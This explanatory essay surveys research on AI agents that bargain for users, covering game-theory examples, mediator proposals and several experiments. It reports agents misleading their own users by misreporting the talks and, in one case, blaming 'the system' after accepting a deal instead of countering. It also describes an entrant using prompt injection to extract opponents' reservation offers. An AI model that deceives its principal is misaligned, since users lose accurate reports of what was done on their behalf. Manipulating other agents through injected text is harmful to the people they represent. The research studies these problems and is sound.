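A tournament win doesn't show that everyone should copy the winning prompt. Each agent faced every other agent but no copies of itself, so NegoMate was never tested against NegoMate. Two copies might fail to agree if each set a demanding minimum. ProcrastinAgent, for example, did much worse against its own copies than its average in the ANAC rerun suggested.

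Some entrants attacked the other agent's software. An agent called Inject+Voss used prompt injection, sending text that its opponents mistook for legitimate instructions, to make them reveal the best offer they were prepared to make. It came second for value claimed but near the bottom for the impression it left, which hurt its overall ranking.

The researchers concluded that agents need training and instructions to resist such attacks, and that theories of negotiation have to cover tactics that would not work on people. They did not test these tactics systematically. Inject+Voss was penalised only because the organisers scored the impression each agent made, which a user who wanted a cheap chair from a stranger would have had little reason to care about. Later experiments, including Microsoft's simulated marketplace, test manipulation of buyers' agents more directly.

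GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even by 2024 standards, and agents built on current models may be harder to trick. Each negotiation was also a one-off, so no agent could build a reputation or punish an opponent later.

### How hard bargaining can pay one user and cost everyone

An invented example shows how sensible individual choices can leave a market worse off. Two agents bargain over a surplus of 10, and each user has told their agent to be either soft or hard. Two soft agents split the surplus equally. A hard agent gets 7 when it faces a soft one. Two hard agents agree only 40% of the time, so each gets 2 on average.

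| Your agent | Your gain if the other agent is soft | Your gain if the other agent is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 5 | 3 |
| Hard | 7 | 2 |

If everyone is soft, a user who switches to a hard agent gains 2. But as hard agents spread, they meet one another more often. If a share *h* of agents is hard, the average gains are:

hard: 7(1 − *h*) + 2*h*

soft: 5(1 − *h*) + 3*h*

These are equal when *h* = 2/3. Nobody then gains by switching, and agents average about 3.67 each, compared with 5 if all were soft. Four ninths of the pairs have two hard agents and lose an average of 6 per pair, which wastes about 27% of the total surplus.

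In the earlier pie example, the patient agent did better against every opponent, so it took over the market. Here the agents are playing what game theorists call a game of chicken. A soft agent does better against a hard opponent than another hard agent would, so some soft agents survive.

The competition's results support parts of this explanation. Colder agents made fewer deals, but they got better terms in the deals they did make, at least in three of the four negotiations. A user's choice of style also affected the other side more than it affected the user.

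The example assumes that a hard agent earns more than a soft one against soft opponents, even counting failed talks, and that two hard agents reach a deal 40% of the time. The competition data don't show the first. Warm agents earned more on average, which could fit the example if over two thirds of the field was hard, but would also fit if cold agents earned less against every kind of opponent. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to report what cold agents earned against warm ones and against other cold ones. Their published estimates average over opponents or treat the two agents' traits separately.

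### Choosing an agent as a game

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that the strategic game begins before anyone makes an offer, when users choose their agents' model, prompt, tools and any extra training. Each user's best choice depends on what others choose, and the outcome can be bad for everybody.

In their main example, two parties negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. Player 2 can also buy a tool that looks up market prices. These are three of the eight possible outcomes, after the cost of the agents:

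| Player 1's agent | Player 2's agent | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap | Cheap, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Cheap | Cheap, with tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |

Whatever the other player does, Player 1 does better with the cheap model, and Player 2 does better with the cheap model and the tool. So they end up in the last row, although both would prefer the first.

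The tool causes most of the harm. With two cheap models, it raises the surplus from 10 to 10.24 but costs 0.91, so the two players together lose. Player 2 buys it anyway because it raises their share of the surplus from 45% to about 53%. Player 2 gains only 0.05 after paying for the tool, while Player 1 loses 0.72.

Madmon and Tennenholtz chose these numbers to illustrate the problem, so the numbers aren't evidence of how common it is. Player 1 also gains only 0.01 by choosing the first row over the last.

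### What a mediator could do

As a remedy, they propose a mediator, such as a platform or regulator, that would influence which agents people choose but not intervene in the negotiation itself. They describe four methods, and the first three would each remove the loss in the hard-and-soft example.

The mediator could restrict the options. If a platform banned hard agents, everyone would use a soft one and get 5. Restricting models or tools is easier than restricting instructions, because a platform can remove a model from a menu but would have to read every prompt to find the hard ones. GPT-4.5's ratings suggest that software could do some of that reading, though users might learn to reword their prompts.

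It could also change the price. With a 2.50 fee on hard agents, a hard agent would earn 4.50 against a soft one, less than the 5 a soft agent would earn. Nobody would then choose a hard agent or pay the fee. Promised rewards can work the same way. Madmon and Tennenholtz give the example of two users who prefer different message formats but whose agents must use the same one. The mediator promises each user a large payment if they choose format A and the other chooses B. This makes A the best choice for both, so they both choose it and the mediator never has to pay.

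In a third method, the mediator coordinates the users' choices by privately recommending one to each. In the hard-and-soft example, the mediator could flip a coin to decide which user to tell to be hard and which to tell to be soft. The user told to be hard expects a soft opponent and gets 7 by complying or 5 by refusing. The user told to be soft expects a hard opponent and gets 3 by complying or 2 by refusing. Both do best by complying, so two hard agents never meet, and each user averages 5 over many negotiations.

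The fourth method is to control what users know. In the example, a platform knows how adventurous its customers want agents to be, but the people who deploy the agents don't. The platform gives each deployer a slightly different recommendation, so that the agents stay varied but are, on average, about as adventurous as customers want. This is the only one of the four examples in which the mediator aims for variety.

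Madmon and Tennenholtz also tried mediation on data from GLEE, a collection of simulated bargaining games between language models. Alice and Bob each choose one of 13 models, and their payoffs are averages over dozens of market settings. In the only equilibrium without a mediator, Alice uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a combined payoff of 0.073.

Restricting both players to Google's Gemini models, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, raised the combined payoff by 11%. A system of recommendations, with vouchers for users who followed them, raised it by 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the method is more useful than the particular recommendations.

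### Objections to mediation

One objection to using a mediator is that markets may correct themselves, since users who lose money with a hard agent can switch. A mediator that bans a tool might also block a useful one. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some markets need no mediator and call for research on how to recognise the ones that do. In the hard-and-soft example, switching stops the share of hard agents from rising above two thirds, but it also returns the share to two thirds whenever it falls below that.

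A mediator can also offer the wrong menu. In the GLEE case, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash was essential because, with that model on the menu, the game has a second equilibrium in which both players choose it and do worse than with no mediator. Menus also go out of date. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) models a regulator that sets market rules while independent developers keep adding models for people to choose from. In this setting, extra options can lower total welfare even when the regulator picks the best possible rules.

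Mediation can also leave some players worse off. If a platform banned the price tool in the contract example, total welfare would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, but Player 2's share would drop from 3.90 to 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could be required to leave nobody worse off, and that its designers should count outsiders such as the tool's maker. Under that rule, the mediator could still steer both players to strong models without the tool, for a total of 8.14. Protecting Player 2 would therefore lower total welfare by 0.33, unless Player 1 could compensate Player 2 directly.

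*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier mediator of this kind, which lets each participant decide whether to delegate their choice to it. The mediator tries to improve results for those who delegate without making any of them worse off. Earlier designs pushed everyone to join by punishing those who stayed out, which tended to leave everyone worse off. In simulations, the voluntary mediator greatly increased total welfare, and when it misjudged what participants wanted, results were about the same as without it. These simulations did not involve language models or bargaining over contracts.

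The mediator's interests also matter. Madmon and Tennenholtz mostly assume a mediator that wants to maximise total welfare. But the platforms best placed to restrict a menu of models often sell models themselves and would have a reason to recommend their own. A retailer's platform might prefer agents that concede to retailers.

Mediation could also make a market more uniform. The best recommendation scheme in the GLEE case would tell Bob to use the same model 91% of the time. This has no downside in a two-player game beyond what the payoffs already include, but in a market with millions of users in Bob's position, most of them would share that model's mistakes.

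## Two markets in which people briefed their own agents

In the MIT competition, agents that shared a model got very different results depending on their instructions. But the people who wrote those instructions had entered a negotiation contest, and most users of a shopping agent will put in less effort.

Economists have reason to expect delegation to make results more alike. Their models often replace a market's many different buyers with one typical buyer, the "representative agent". If everyone had the same AI bargain for them, a real market might come to resemble those models.

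### One car and hundreds of playbooks

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) tested this with a used car, a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles. The seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could go to a dealer and pay $22,000, so every sale had a surplus of $4,000. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's. The researchers asked for a "strategic playbook" that would work in many situations, showed people good and bad examples, and let them run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting.

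All participants had the same goal, because each one's bonus was the average surplus their two agents won, divided by 1,000. An average of $2,000 earned a $2 bonus, and failed talks counted as zero. This design removes most of the ordinary reasons two people get different prices, such as one needing the car more.

Some of the study's figures come second-hand from eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*. eLLMo sells simulated customers for testing web pages, so it has an interest in showing that instructions shape how an agent behaves. By its account, 299 people wrote playbooks, and every buyer's agent met the sellers' agents in talks of up to 12 rounds. All the agents ran on one model. Imas's slides don't name it, but the paper's date means it is from 2025 or earlier. Another 304 people bargained over the same car themselves, each as buyer or seller against one other person.

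The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports "if anything, greater dispersion" among the agents' results than among the humans'. eLLMo puts the difference in variance at 16.5%. That is a difference of about 8% in standard deviation, so if the humans' results typically fell $1,000 from their average, the agents' would fall about $1,080 from theirs. Delegation clearly didn't narrow the spread of results, but there is only modest evidence that it widened it.

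The distribution of results changed more. About 35% of the human deals split the surplus equally, at $20,000, compared with about 14% of the agents' deals. eLLMo's explanation is that people feel social pressure to be fair, whereas an agent considers fairness only if the person who briefed it mentioned it. Some of the agents' negotiations left the seller with almost nothing.

Because each playbook met many opponents, the researchers could calculate how well each author's agents did on average. According to eLLMo, differences between authors accounted for about 73% of the variation in how the surplus was divided. The remaining 27% would include randomness in the model's replies and anything specific to one pairing. The same calculation isn't possible for people who each bargained only once, so the 73% figure can't show whether personal differences matter more with agents than without them.

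### Machine fluency

Imas's slides report that people's measured traits, including demographics, personality, attitudes to risk and negotiating experience, explained about 17% of the variation. A numerical summary of the instructions' wording explained 63%.

Some of the traits were linked to different results once people delegated. Among human sellers, women got worse results than men, but sellers' agents instructed by women did better than those instructed by men, even though the agents had no information about who wrote their instructions.

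The researchers use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what its user wants. They found that fluency varied a lot between people and that people's characteristics partly predicted it. They also warn of "specification hazard", the risk that an agent pursues something close to its user's goal instead of the goal itself. In eLLMo's example, an agent told to get the best deal possible might instead avoid conflict or try to finish quickly.

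eLLMo attributes everything that the measured traits left unexplained, about 83% of the variation, to fluency. That is too much, because the 83% includes the model's randomness. If the percentages all refer to the same total, authors account for 73 points and their measured traits for 17 of those, which leaves 56 for everything else about the authors. Part of that could be luck, such as a phrase that happened to work well on this model.

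Fluency would matter most to people who use agents often. In a single sale, a buyer's result also depends on the seller's instructions and on chance. Over many sales, the effects of different sellers and chance average out, while the buyer's instructions stay the same. If the 73% divides evenly between buyers and sellers, buyers' instructions would explain about 37% of the differences between buyers in a single sale, but about 98% of the differences in their averages over 100 sales with randomly chosen sellers. A shopper could easily leave the same instructions in place for 100 small purchases.

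The experiment probably overstates how varied instructions would be in an ordinary market. Participants had to write a playbook, and they earned more if it worked. Many users of a consumer product will write one line or nothing, so their agents will bargain according to the company's default instructions and the model's usual behavior. Researchers who want to test this can build on emaadmanzoor's *Haggle For Me, Computer*, an independent version of the experiment in which users supply strategies through a website. This version sets the dealer's price at $20,000, which halves the surplus.

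### What a wide spread can hide

A market can have widely varying prices and still suffer from a bias that every agent shares. In a simplified form, the price of one car is:

price = *m* + *s* − *b* + *e*

Here *m* is the price that the model tends to reach with average instructions, *s* is what this seller's instructions add, *b* is what this buyer's instructions take off, and *e* is chance. *m* is the same in every sale, so prices differ only because of *s*, *b* and *e*.

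If the model concedes slightly too easily when it sells, so that *m* is $19,500 instead of $20,000, every seller loses $500. The spread of prices stays the same, and so does the 73% of the variation that comes from the people who briefed the agents. So the finding that instructions drive the variation doesn't rule out a shared bias.

To detect a bias in the model, researchers have to change the model or compare the average price with a benchmark. Imas and colleagues tried better models and found "not much of a difference", according to the slides. That is somewhat reassuring, although several models could share a bias if they learned from similar text. eLLMo also reports that participants instructed buyers' agents more effectively than sellers' agents, but the same pattern would appear if the model was better at buying than at selling.

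Agents can also become more alike in what they buy while still paying different prices. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared human shoppers with AI agents that simulated those same people. The agents closely matched their humans on whether to buy, but 45% of the agents' selections were duplicates, compared with 23% of the humans', and the humans were happier with their choices. The agents in this study shopped but did not bargain, so it has no direct bearing on bargaining. In a market with limited stock, though, buyers who want the same few items have to compete for them, which would strengthen the sellers' position before bargaining begins.

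### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the company's employees let agents trade their real belongings, whereas the car in the first experiment was imaginary. The market ran for a week in the San Francisco office in December 2025, and Anthropic published the results in April 2026.

Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic used the answers to set each agent's prompt. Everyone had $100 to spend, and after the experiment they received a gift card for that amount, plus or minus the value of their trades.

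The agents posted listings and haggled in Slack, a workplace messaging program, where software gave them turns at random. They closed deals without consulting their users. Unlike an agent in the car experiment, each could seek a deal with any of 68 other agents and switch to another if talks went badly.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned which market was real only after completing a survey about all four. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then met to exchange the goods.

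Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents. Anthropic compared sales of the same items across the four markets, 782 sales in all. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. If the model made no difference, chance would produce gaps this large about 3% and 1.5% of the time, respectively. The gaps are substantial given that the median price was $12 and the average was $20.05. In an extreme case, the same person's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

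The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both were Opus, a gap of $5.55. These averages cover different items, so they exaggerate the effect of the buyer's model. In the like-for-like comparison, the estimated effect is only $2.45. Even that may be too high, because the agents chose whom to deal with, and Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

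The two estimates also suggest what would happen if everyone upgraded. The table shows this for an item that would sell for $20 between two Haiku agents, assuming that the effects add up.

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $20.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.55 |
| Opus | Opus | $20.23 |

A user gets a better price with Opus whichever model the other side uses. But when both sides use Opus, the price is only 23 cents different from when neither does. If Opus costs more to run, both sides could end up worse off, as in Madmon and Tennenholtz's contract example.

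Better agents could still make a market more valuable by finding deals that weaker ones miss. In the mixed markets, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, but Haiku users might otherwise have made some of those deals. If an Opus agent buys a lamp before a Haiku agent gets to it, the Opus user gains a deal without increasing the market's total. A better test would compare the total gains in the all-Opus and mixed markets, although two markets of each kind would give only a rough answer.

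### Did the users notice?

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the deal was balanced and 1 and 7 meant it favoured opposite sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Opus users were about 0.2 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

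The fairness averages may hide some dissatisfaction. If the scale ran from "unfair to the buyer" to "unfair to the seller", Haiku users' losses as buyers and as sellers would have pulled the average in opposite directions.

A ranking of all four markets avoids that problem but involves few people. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. People may therefore have noticed the difference, and the survey may have been too small to detect it.

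They also had little evidence for judging their agents. A seller who gets $18 for a lamp can't see that another agent would have got $20.68. Participants in the experiment saw the results of all four markets side by side, but a real user would see only one. A user with a poor agent could lose a few dollars per deal for years without seeing a reason to switch. Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* also describes large differences in skill between models in simulated consumer sales, so the problem is probably not limited to these two.

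The participants were volunteers from a company that makes AI agents, trading with colleagues for small sums. Anthropic also didn't make the market especially competitive. These conditions probably made people more trusting and the agents' opponents gentler than they would be elsewhere. They cast less doubt on the price gap between the models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets. The gap may be larger or smaller with other models, and newer ones have since replaced Opus 4.5.

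### Why instructions mattered in one market and not in the other

Some of Anthropic's employees asked for a friendly negotiator and others for a tough one. One wanted their agent to open with very low offers when buying, and another wanted to seem nice to coworkers. Claude read the interviews and identified who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Their instructions had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, but chance could easily have produced both differences. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference fell to about $1 and was not significant.

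Anthropic concluded that the choice of model mattered much more than instructions, and acknowledged that this is somewhat in tension with the results of Imas and colleagues. The agents could follow instructions, though. When one employee asked an agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, it haggled in that voice throughout.

Part of the conflict may come from imprecise estimates. Working backwards from Anthropic's significance test shows that the data are compatible with aggressive buyers paying anything from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. A $3.30 saving would be larger than the $2.45 buyers gained from having Opus. So Anthropic found good evidence that the model mattered, but only weak evidence that aggressive instructions made no difference.

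The two studies also measured different things. Anthropic sorted people by whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining, while Imas and colleagues compared whole playbooks, which could set the opening offer, how fast to concede and when to walk away. Two playbooks with equally aggressive tones can lead to very different prices if one sets a better opening offer.

The MIT competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) produced both patterns with a single model. Results differed widely between prompts, but warmth and dominance explained very little of the variation. This makes the difference in measurement the most convincing explanation. An agent's results may depend heavily on exact instructions about what to do and only slightly on being told to be tough.

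Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, which probably removed another part of the effect, because a seller who tells their agent to start at $80 instead of $55 is telling it to bargain harder. Anthropic had a good reason to adjust, since people with better things to sell also ask for more. But the $1 estimate therefore covers only what aggressive instructions achieved beyond setting a higher price.

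Incentives and practice may have contributed too. The people who wrote the car playbooks earned money only by winning surplus, and they could test and revise their drafts. Anthropic's employees had one short interview and no practice rounds, and some of them also cared about their reputation in the office. The employees' agents sometimes had so little information that they had to guess, and one bought its user a snowboard identical to the one the user already owned.

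Anthropic's office market may have limited what tough bargaining could achieve, because an agent facing an unreasonable seller could spend its money on something else. By contrast, two agents bargaining over one car with a $4,000 surplus have to agree with each other or get nothing, so a firm agent can push the price a long way.

The studies also disagree about how much the model matters. Better models made little difference to the car sales but a clear difference in Anthropic's office market. The results would be consistent if Imas and colleagues upgraded the buyers' and sellers' agents together, because Anthropic estimates that upgrading both sides leaves the price almost unchanged. The instructions could also explain the difference, since a detailed playbook leaves less for the model to decide, whereas Anthropic's agents had to find partners and judge what second-hand goods were worth.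 An experiment that randomly assigned both models and instructions in the same market could separate these explanations.

### When the user stays involved

In both markets, people briefed their agents and then had no further say. Many real products involve the user for longer. Meta's Muse, for example, checks with its user before it buys anything.

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested whether this changes how agents bargain. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. Both agents in a negotiation used the same model. In half of the runs, neither agent had a user to talk to, and each had its side's preferences in its prompt. In the other half, one agent had an active user, simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and had to learn the preferences by asking. It could consult the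 user privately at any point and needed the user's consent to close a deal. The user could not see what the agents wrote to each other.

The side with an active user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain varied greatly between games.

| Game | What the two sides negotiate | Change in payout with an active user |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | The price of one good | +35.8% |
| Ultimatum | How to split $100 | +25.9% |
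| Service Contract | Hourly rate and length of contract | +19.2% |
| Bike Sale | The price of a bicycle | +12.4% |
| Car Sale | The price of a used car | +1.4% |
| CaSiNo | Food, water and firewood | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Deal or No Deal | Books, hats and balls | −0.7% (not significant) |

Agents with a user bargained harder in most of the games. They opened with more ambitious offers, conceded in smaller steps, and made an average of 5.0 offers, compared with 2.9 for agents without a user. Bargaining harder helps when agents are only dividing a fixed amount. In CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal, agents can also gain by finding good trades between items, and having a user didn't help them do that. The service contract had two issues and still showed a gain, but the size of the gain is very uncertain (19.2% ± 18.4 points).

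The gain came from what the user contributed. It disappeared when the simulated user answered every message with something like "I'll leave it to you". When the user took part in the opening briefing conversation and then became passive, the gain was 7.0%, about half of the full amount.

Some of the 13.7% gain may come from a second model's advice. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user, and it may negotiate better than many real users, or than some of the agents it was advising. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most from having a user, at 19.0%, while Terra gained 9.6% when it was also the agent. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which was not statistically significant.

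### Misleading conduct

Agents with a user also behaved worse. Pan and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check the transcripts for false claims, invented urgency and similar conduct. In 14.3% of negotiations, the agent treated its own user this way, most often by misreporting the talks. One agent urged its user to accept a deal, claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Another told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

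Some rise in this figure was inevitable, because an agent can only mislead its user if it has one. Problems in how agents treated the other side are a fairer comparison, and these roughly doubled, from 2.6% to 5.5% of negotiations. Most were inaccurate statements about the state of the talks, which could be honest mistakes. Longer conversations explained about a third of the increase.

Agents were also more likely to present a flexible preference as a fixed limit in negotiations that involved a user (17.4%) than in those that didn't (2.9%). In one case, the user described a figure as a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent then told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

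None of the misleading conduct was linked to higher payouts, so users can't recognise it by looking at their results. The payout gain depended on real input, but much of the bad behaviour also appeared with the passive user, whose agent misled or pressured them in 8.6% of negotiations. Pan and colleagues did not establish why a user's mere presence was enough to cause much of it.

### If both sides had active users

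The 13.7% is an advantage over an opponent whose user is absent. Any claim about what would happen if both users were active is an inference, though in some of the games simple arithmetic limits the possible results.

In the ultimatum game, the two sides have $100 to split. Suppose each averages $50 when neither has a user. A gain of 25.9% would bring the side with a user to about $63 and leave the other with at most $37. If both had users, their average still couldn't exceed $50, so they couldn't both gain.

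The users might even end up with less than they started with. Two agents that both open high and concede slowly are more likely to reach the turn limit, which leaves each side with nothing, and either user can also veto the final deal. If 10% of the talks failed as a result, both sides would average $45. Staying involved would still make sense for each user, because $45 is better than the $37 they would get by leaving their agent alone against an active opponent. This would be another prisoner's dilemma, like the choice between patient and impatient agents in the pie example.

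If agents without users were missing many worthwhile deals, users could help both sides by preventing those failures, and the gains would cancel less completely. Users might also help by explaining their priorities more fully, which would make good trades between issues easier to find. The results from CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal give little sign of that, although users on both sides might together provide information that one user can't.

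When both agents mislead their own users, the harm to one user would not cancel the harm to the other. If each agent misled or pressured its user in 14.3% of negotiations, independently of the other agent, about 27% of negotiations would have at least one affected user. Two copies of one model might mislead or pressure their users in the same negotiations, which would lower the 27% but leave the total number of affected users the same.

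The rate depended heavily on the model. Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in 50% of negotiations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. If everyone in a market used the same model, Haiku 4.5 would mislead or pressure about thirty times as many users as GPT-5.6 Terra.

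## Supply contracts negotiated between copies of one model

When people write their own agents' briefs, the results combine the effects of the model and the brief. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) isolated the model's effect by giving every buyer's agent one set of instructions and every seller's agent another, and varying only the model. They tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (the Qwen models), in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract.

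The core experiment consisted of 2,160 negotiations. Each model bargained only with copies of itself, as it would in a market where everyone used that model and nobody customised it.

### The contract

A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have to agree on the number of units and the total payment. Units the buyer can't resell are worth nothing. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40 on average), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns making offers, each with a message, for up to ten rounds. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

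The best order equals average demand. An extra unit costs $30 and brings in $60 if it sells, so it's worth making if it has at least an even chance of selling. The right order creates a surplus of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. The payment divides that surplus, and ordering too much or too little reduces it.

A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that its demand is low, because a seller who believes this will expect a smaller total profit and may accept a lower payment. A buyer whose demand really is low may then have to prove it, for example by ordering so few units that a buyer with high demand would lose too much by copying the order.

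Liang and Xu compared the agents' behavior with the game's perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by changing its strategy and the seller correctly updates its beliefs about demand after each of the buyer's offers. Feng, Lai and Lu (2015) had worked out the equilibrium for this kind of contract in *Dynamic Bargaining in a Supply Chain with Asymmetric Demand Information*. Liang and Xu used that solution for negotiations the seller opens and derived their own for those the buyer opens.

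In equilibrium, a buyer who makes the first offer gets a deal in round one. When the seller makes the first offer, a buyer with high demand accepts at once, and a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Deals take 1.25 rounds on average, and almost no surplus is lost. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem can't explain a failure to agree here, because a deal is always possible. For example, 40 units for $1,680 would be profitable for the seller and either kind of buyer.

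The agents' instructions included all the formulas, costs and probabilities, and a rule never to accept a loss, but did not explain the equilibrium strategy.

### Nearly every negotiation ends in a deal

The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of the core negotiations and realised 95.4% of the available surplus, before any cost of delay.

| Models | Deals | Surplus realised before delay | Average rounds | Deals that lose money for one side |
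|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 1.25 | none |

This agreement rate is far higher than in the MIT competition, where about a third of the negotiations failed. The choice of model explains only part of the difference, because GPT-4o-mini, which ran every agent at MIT, reached agreement in 91% of its negotiations here. The MIT entrants wrote prompts to beat one another, whereas Liang and Xu's instructions were neutral. Each side at MIT could also go to a store if a negotiation failed, while here both sides got nothing.

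Most of the missing 4.6% of the surplus comes from deals with the wrong quantity, and about a quarter comes from failed talks. The wrong quantities came mainly from buyers with high demand, who ordered 74 units on average when 80 would have been best. Some of them may have been bluffing. When Liang and Xu had another model classify the buyers' messages and private reasoning, buyers with high demand posed as the other type in 14% of their turns, compared with 1% for buyers with low demand. But the bluffing didn't follow the theory closely, because buyers bluffed less when waiting cost them more, and the theory predicts they would bluff more.

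### Does the delay matter?

The agents needed 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice as many as in equilibrium. To measure the loss from delay, Liang and Xu gave each side a discount factor, the share of a deal's value that remains after one more round. A deal in round three is worth 81% (0.9²) of the same deal in round one if the factor is 0.9, and 16% if it is 0.4. The two sides lost 21–34% of the available surplus to delay, depending on their discount factors.

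Some of this delay would occur even in equilibrium, where it would waste about 3–4% of the surplus. The agents' excess delay therefore wasted about 18–29% of the surplus.

The assumed cost per round is harder to defend, because two AI agents can exchange offers in seconds. A discount factor of 0.9 means the surplus loses a tenth of its value each round. At an interest rate of 10% a year, losing that much would take a little over a year. Two extra rounds of ten seconds each would cost about a hundredth of a cent on a $2,160 surplus. Even if a manager took a week to approve each offer, the interest would be about 0.2% a round.

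Liang and Xu accept this and describe the discounted results as a stress test. They also suggest that the discount factor could represent the risk that talks break down between rounds. A factor of 0.9 is right if there is a 10% chance each round that another customer takes the stock, or if a seasonal product loses a tenth of its sales while the parties haggle. But they didn't estimate how common such risks are, so the 21–34% applies only to markets where a party that waits can lose the deal or much of its value.

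Another 540 negotiations made no mention of discounting. The agents took longer, averaging 4.02 rounds compared with 3.39 when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, and realised the same 95% of the surplus. For agents that exchange offers in seconds and face no rivals, 95% is a better estimate of efficiency than the 66% that remains after discounting.

The choice between these measures changes which model looks best. Qwen3-Max realised 98.7% of the surplus before discounting, but it was the slowest model in the core experiment, and after discounting it came last with 50.8%. Gemini-2.5-Flash, an older and cheaper model, came first with 79.3%.

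Sellers caused part of the delay by opening with offers of about 60 units on average, halfway between the right quantities for high and low demand. That order would waste 17% of the surplus if demand was high and 38% if it was low, so the agents needed at least one more round to correct it. Buyers who opened usually asked for about the right quantity, but their negotiations took just as long because the agents then haggled over the payment. When Liang and Xu let GPT-5.2 reason more before each move, its negotiations shortened slightly, from 2.95 rounds to 2.53, with no clear change in who got the surplus.

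In Davis and Hyndman's *Private Information and Dynamic Bargaining in Supply Chains* (2021), people also took longer to negotiate supply contracts when the supplier's cost was private, though they did not fail to agree more often. Suppliers with high private costs earned only 20% of the total profit because buyers bargained as if costs were low. These suppliers earned much more when they could prove their costs. Liang and Xu's buyers could talk about demand but had no way to prove it. Software agents could in principle exchange verified sales records, which might reduce both bluffing and the number of rounds.

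### Contracts that lose money for one side

A contract that loses a user money is a worse failure than one reached slowly, and measuring it requires no assumption about the value of time. In the core experiment, flagship models never agreed to a money-losing contract, while mid-tier models did so in 0.6% of their deals and baseline models in 19.2%.

The baseline figure combines very different rates, from 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B to 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini-2.5-Flash and all the mid-tier and flagship models can reason through a problem before answering. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B can't, but they are also the oldest models in the study, so the results don't show whether reasoning or general progress made the difference. Either way, the problem had mostly disappeared from models current in early 2026.

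The mistakes were simple. A buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units, reasoning that this left a small profit, but it could expect only about $2,161 in sales. A seller offered 45 units for $900, although they cost $1,350 to make. Buyers made 79% of these errors, probably because a seller only has to multiply units by cost, while a buyer has to estimate sales under uncertain demand.

The $2,400 contract counts as 100% efficient because it is for exactly the right quantity, even though the seller gains $1,200 and the buyer loses about $239. If every agent in a market ran on GPT-4o-mini, buyers would lose money on about a third of contracts.

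The remedy is a short program that calculates the profit on each offer and blocks the agent from accepting a loss, as Liang and Xu recommend for weaker models. The program needs the user's costs and expected sales, which procurement departments usually know but consumers often don't. Agents in simulated consumer purchases fail in a similar way, by spending more than their users' budgets.

### Who gets the surplus

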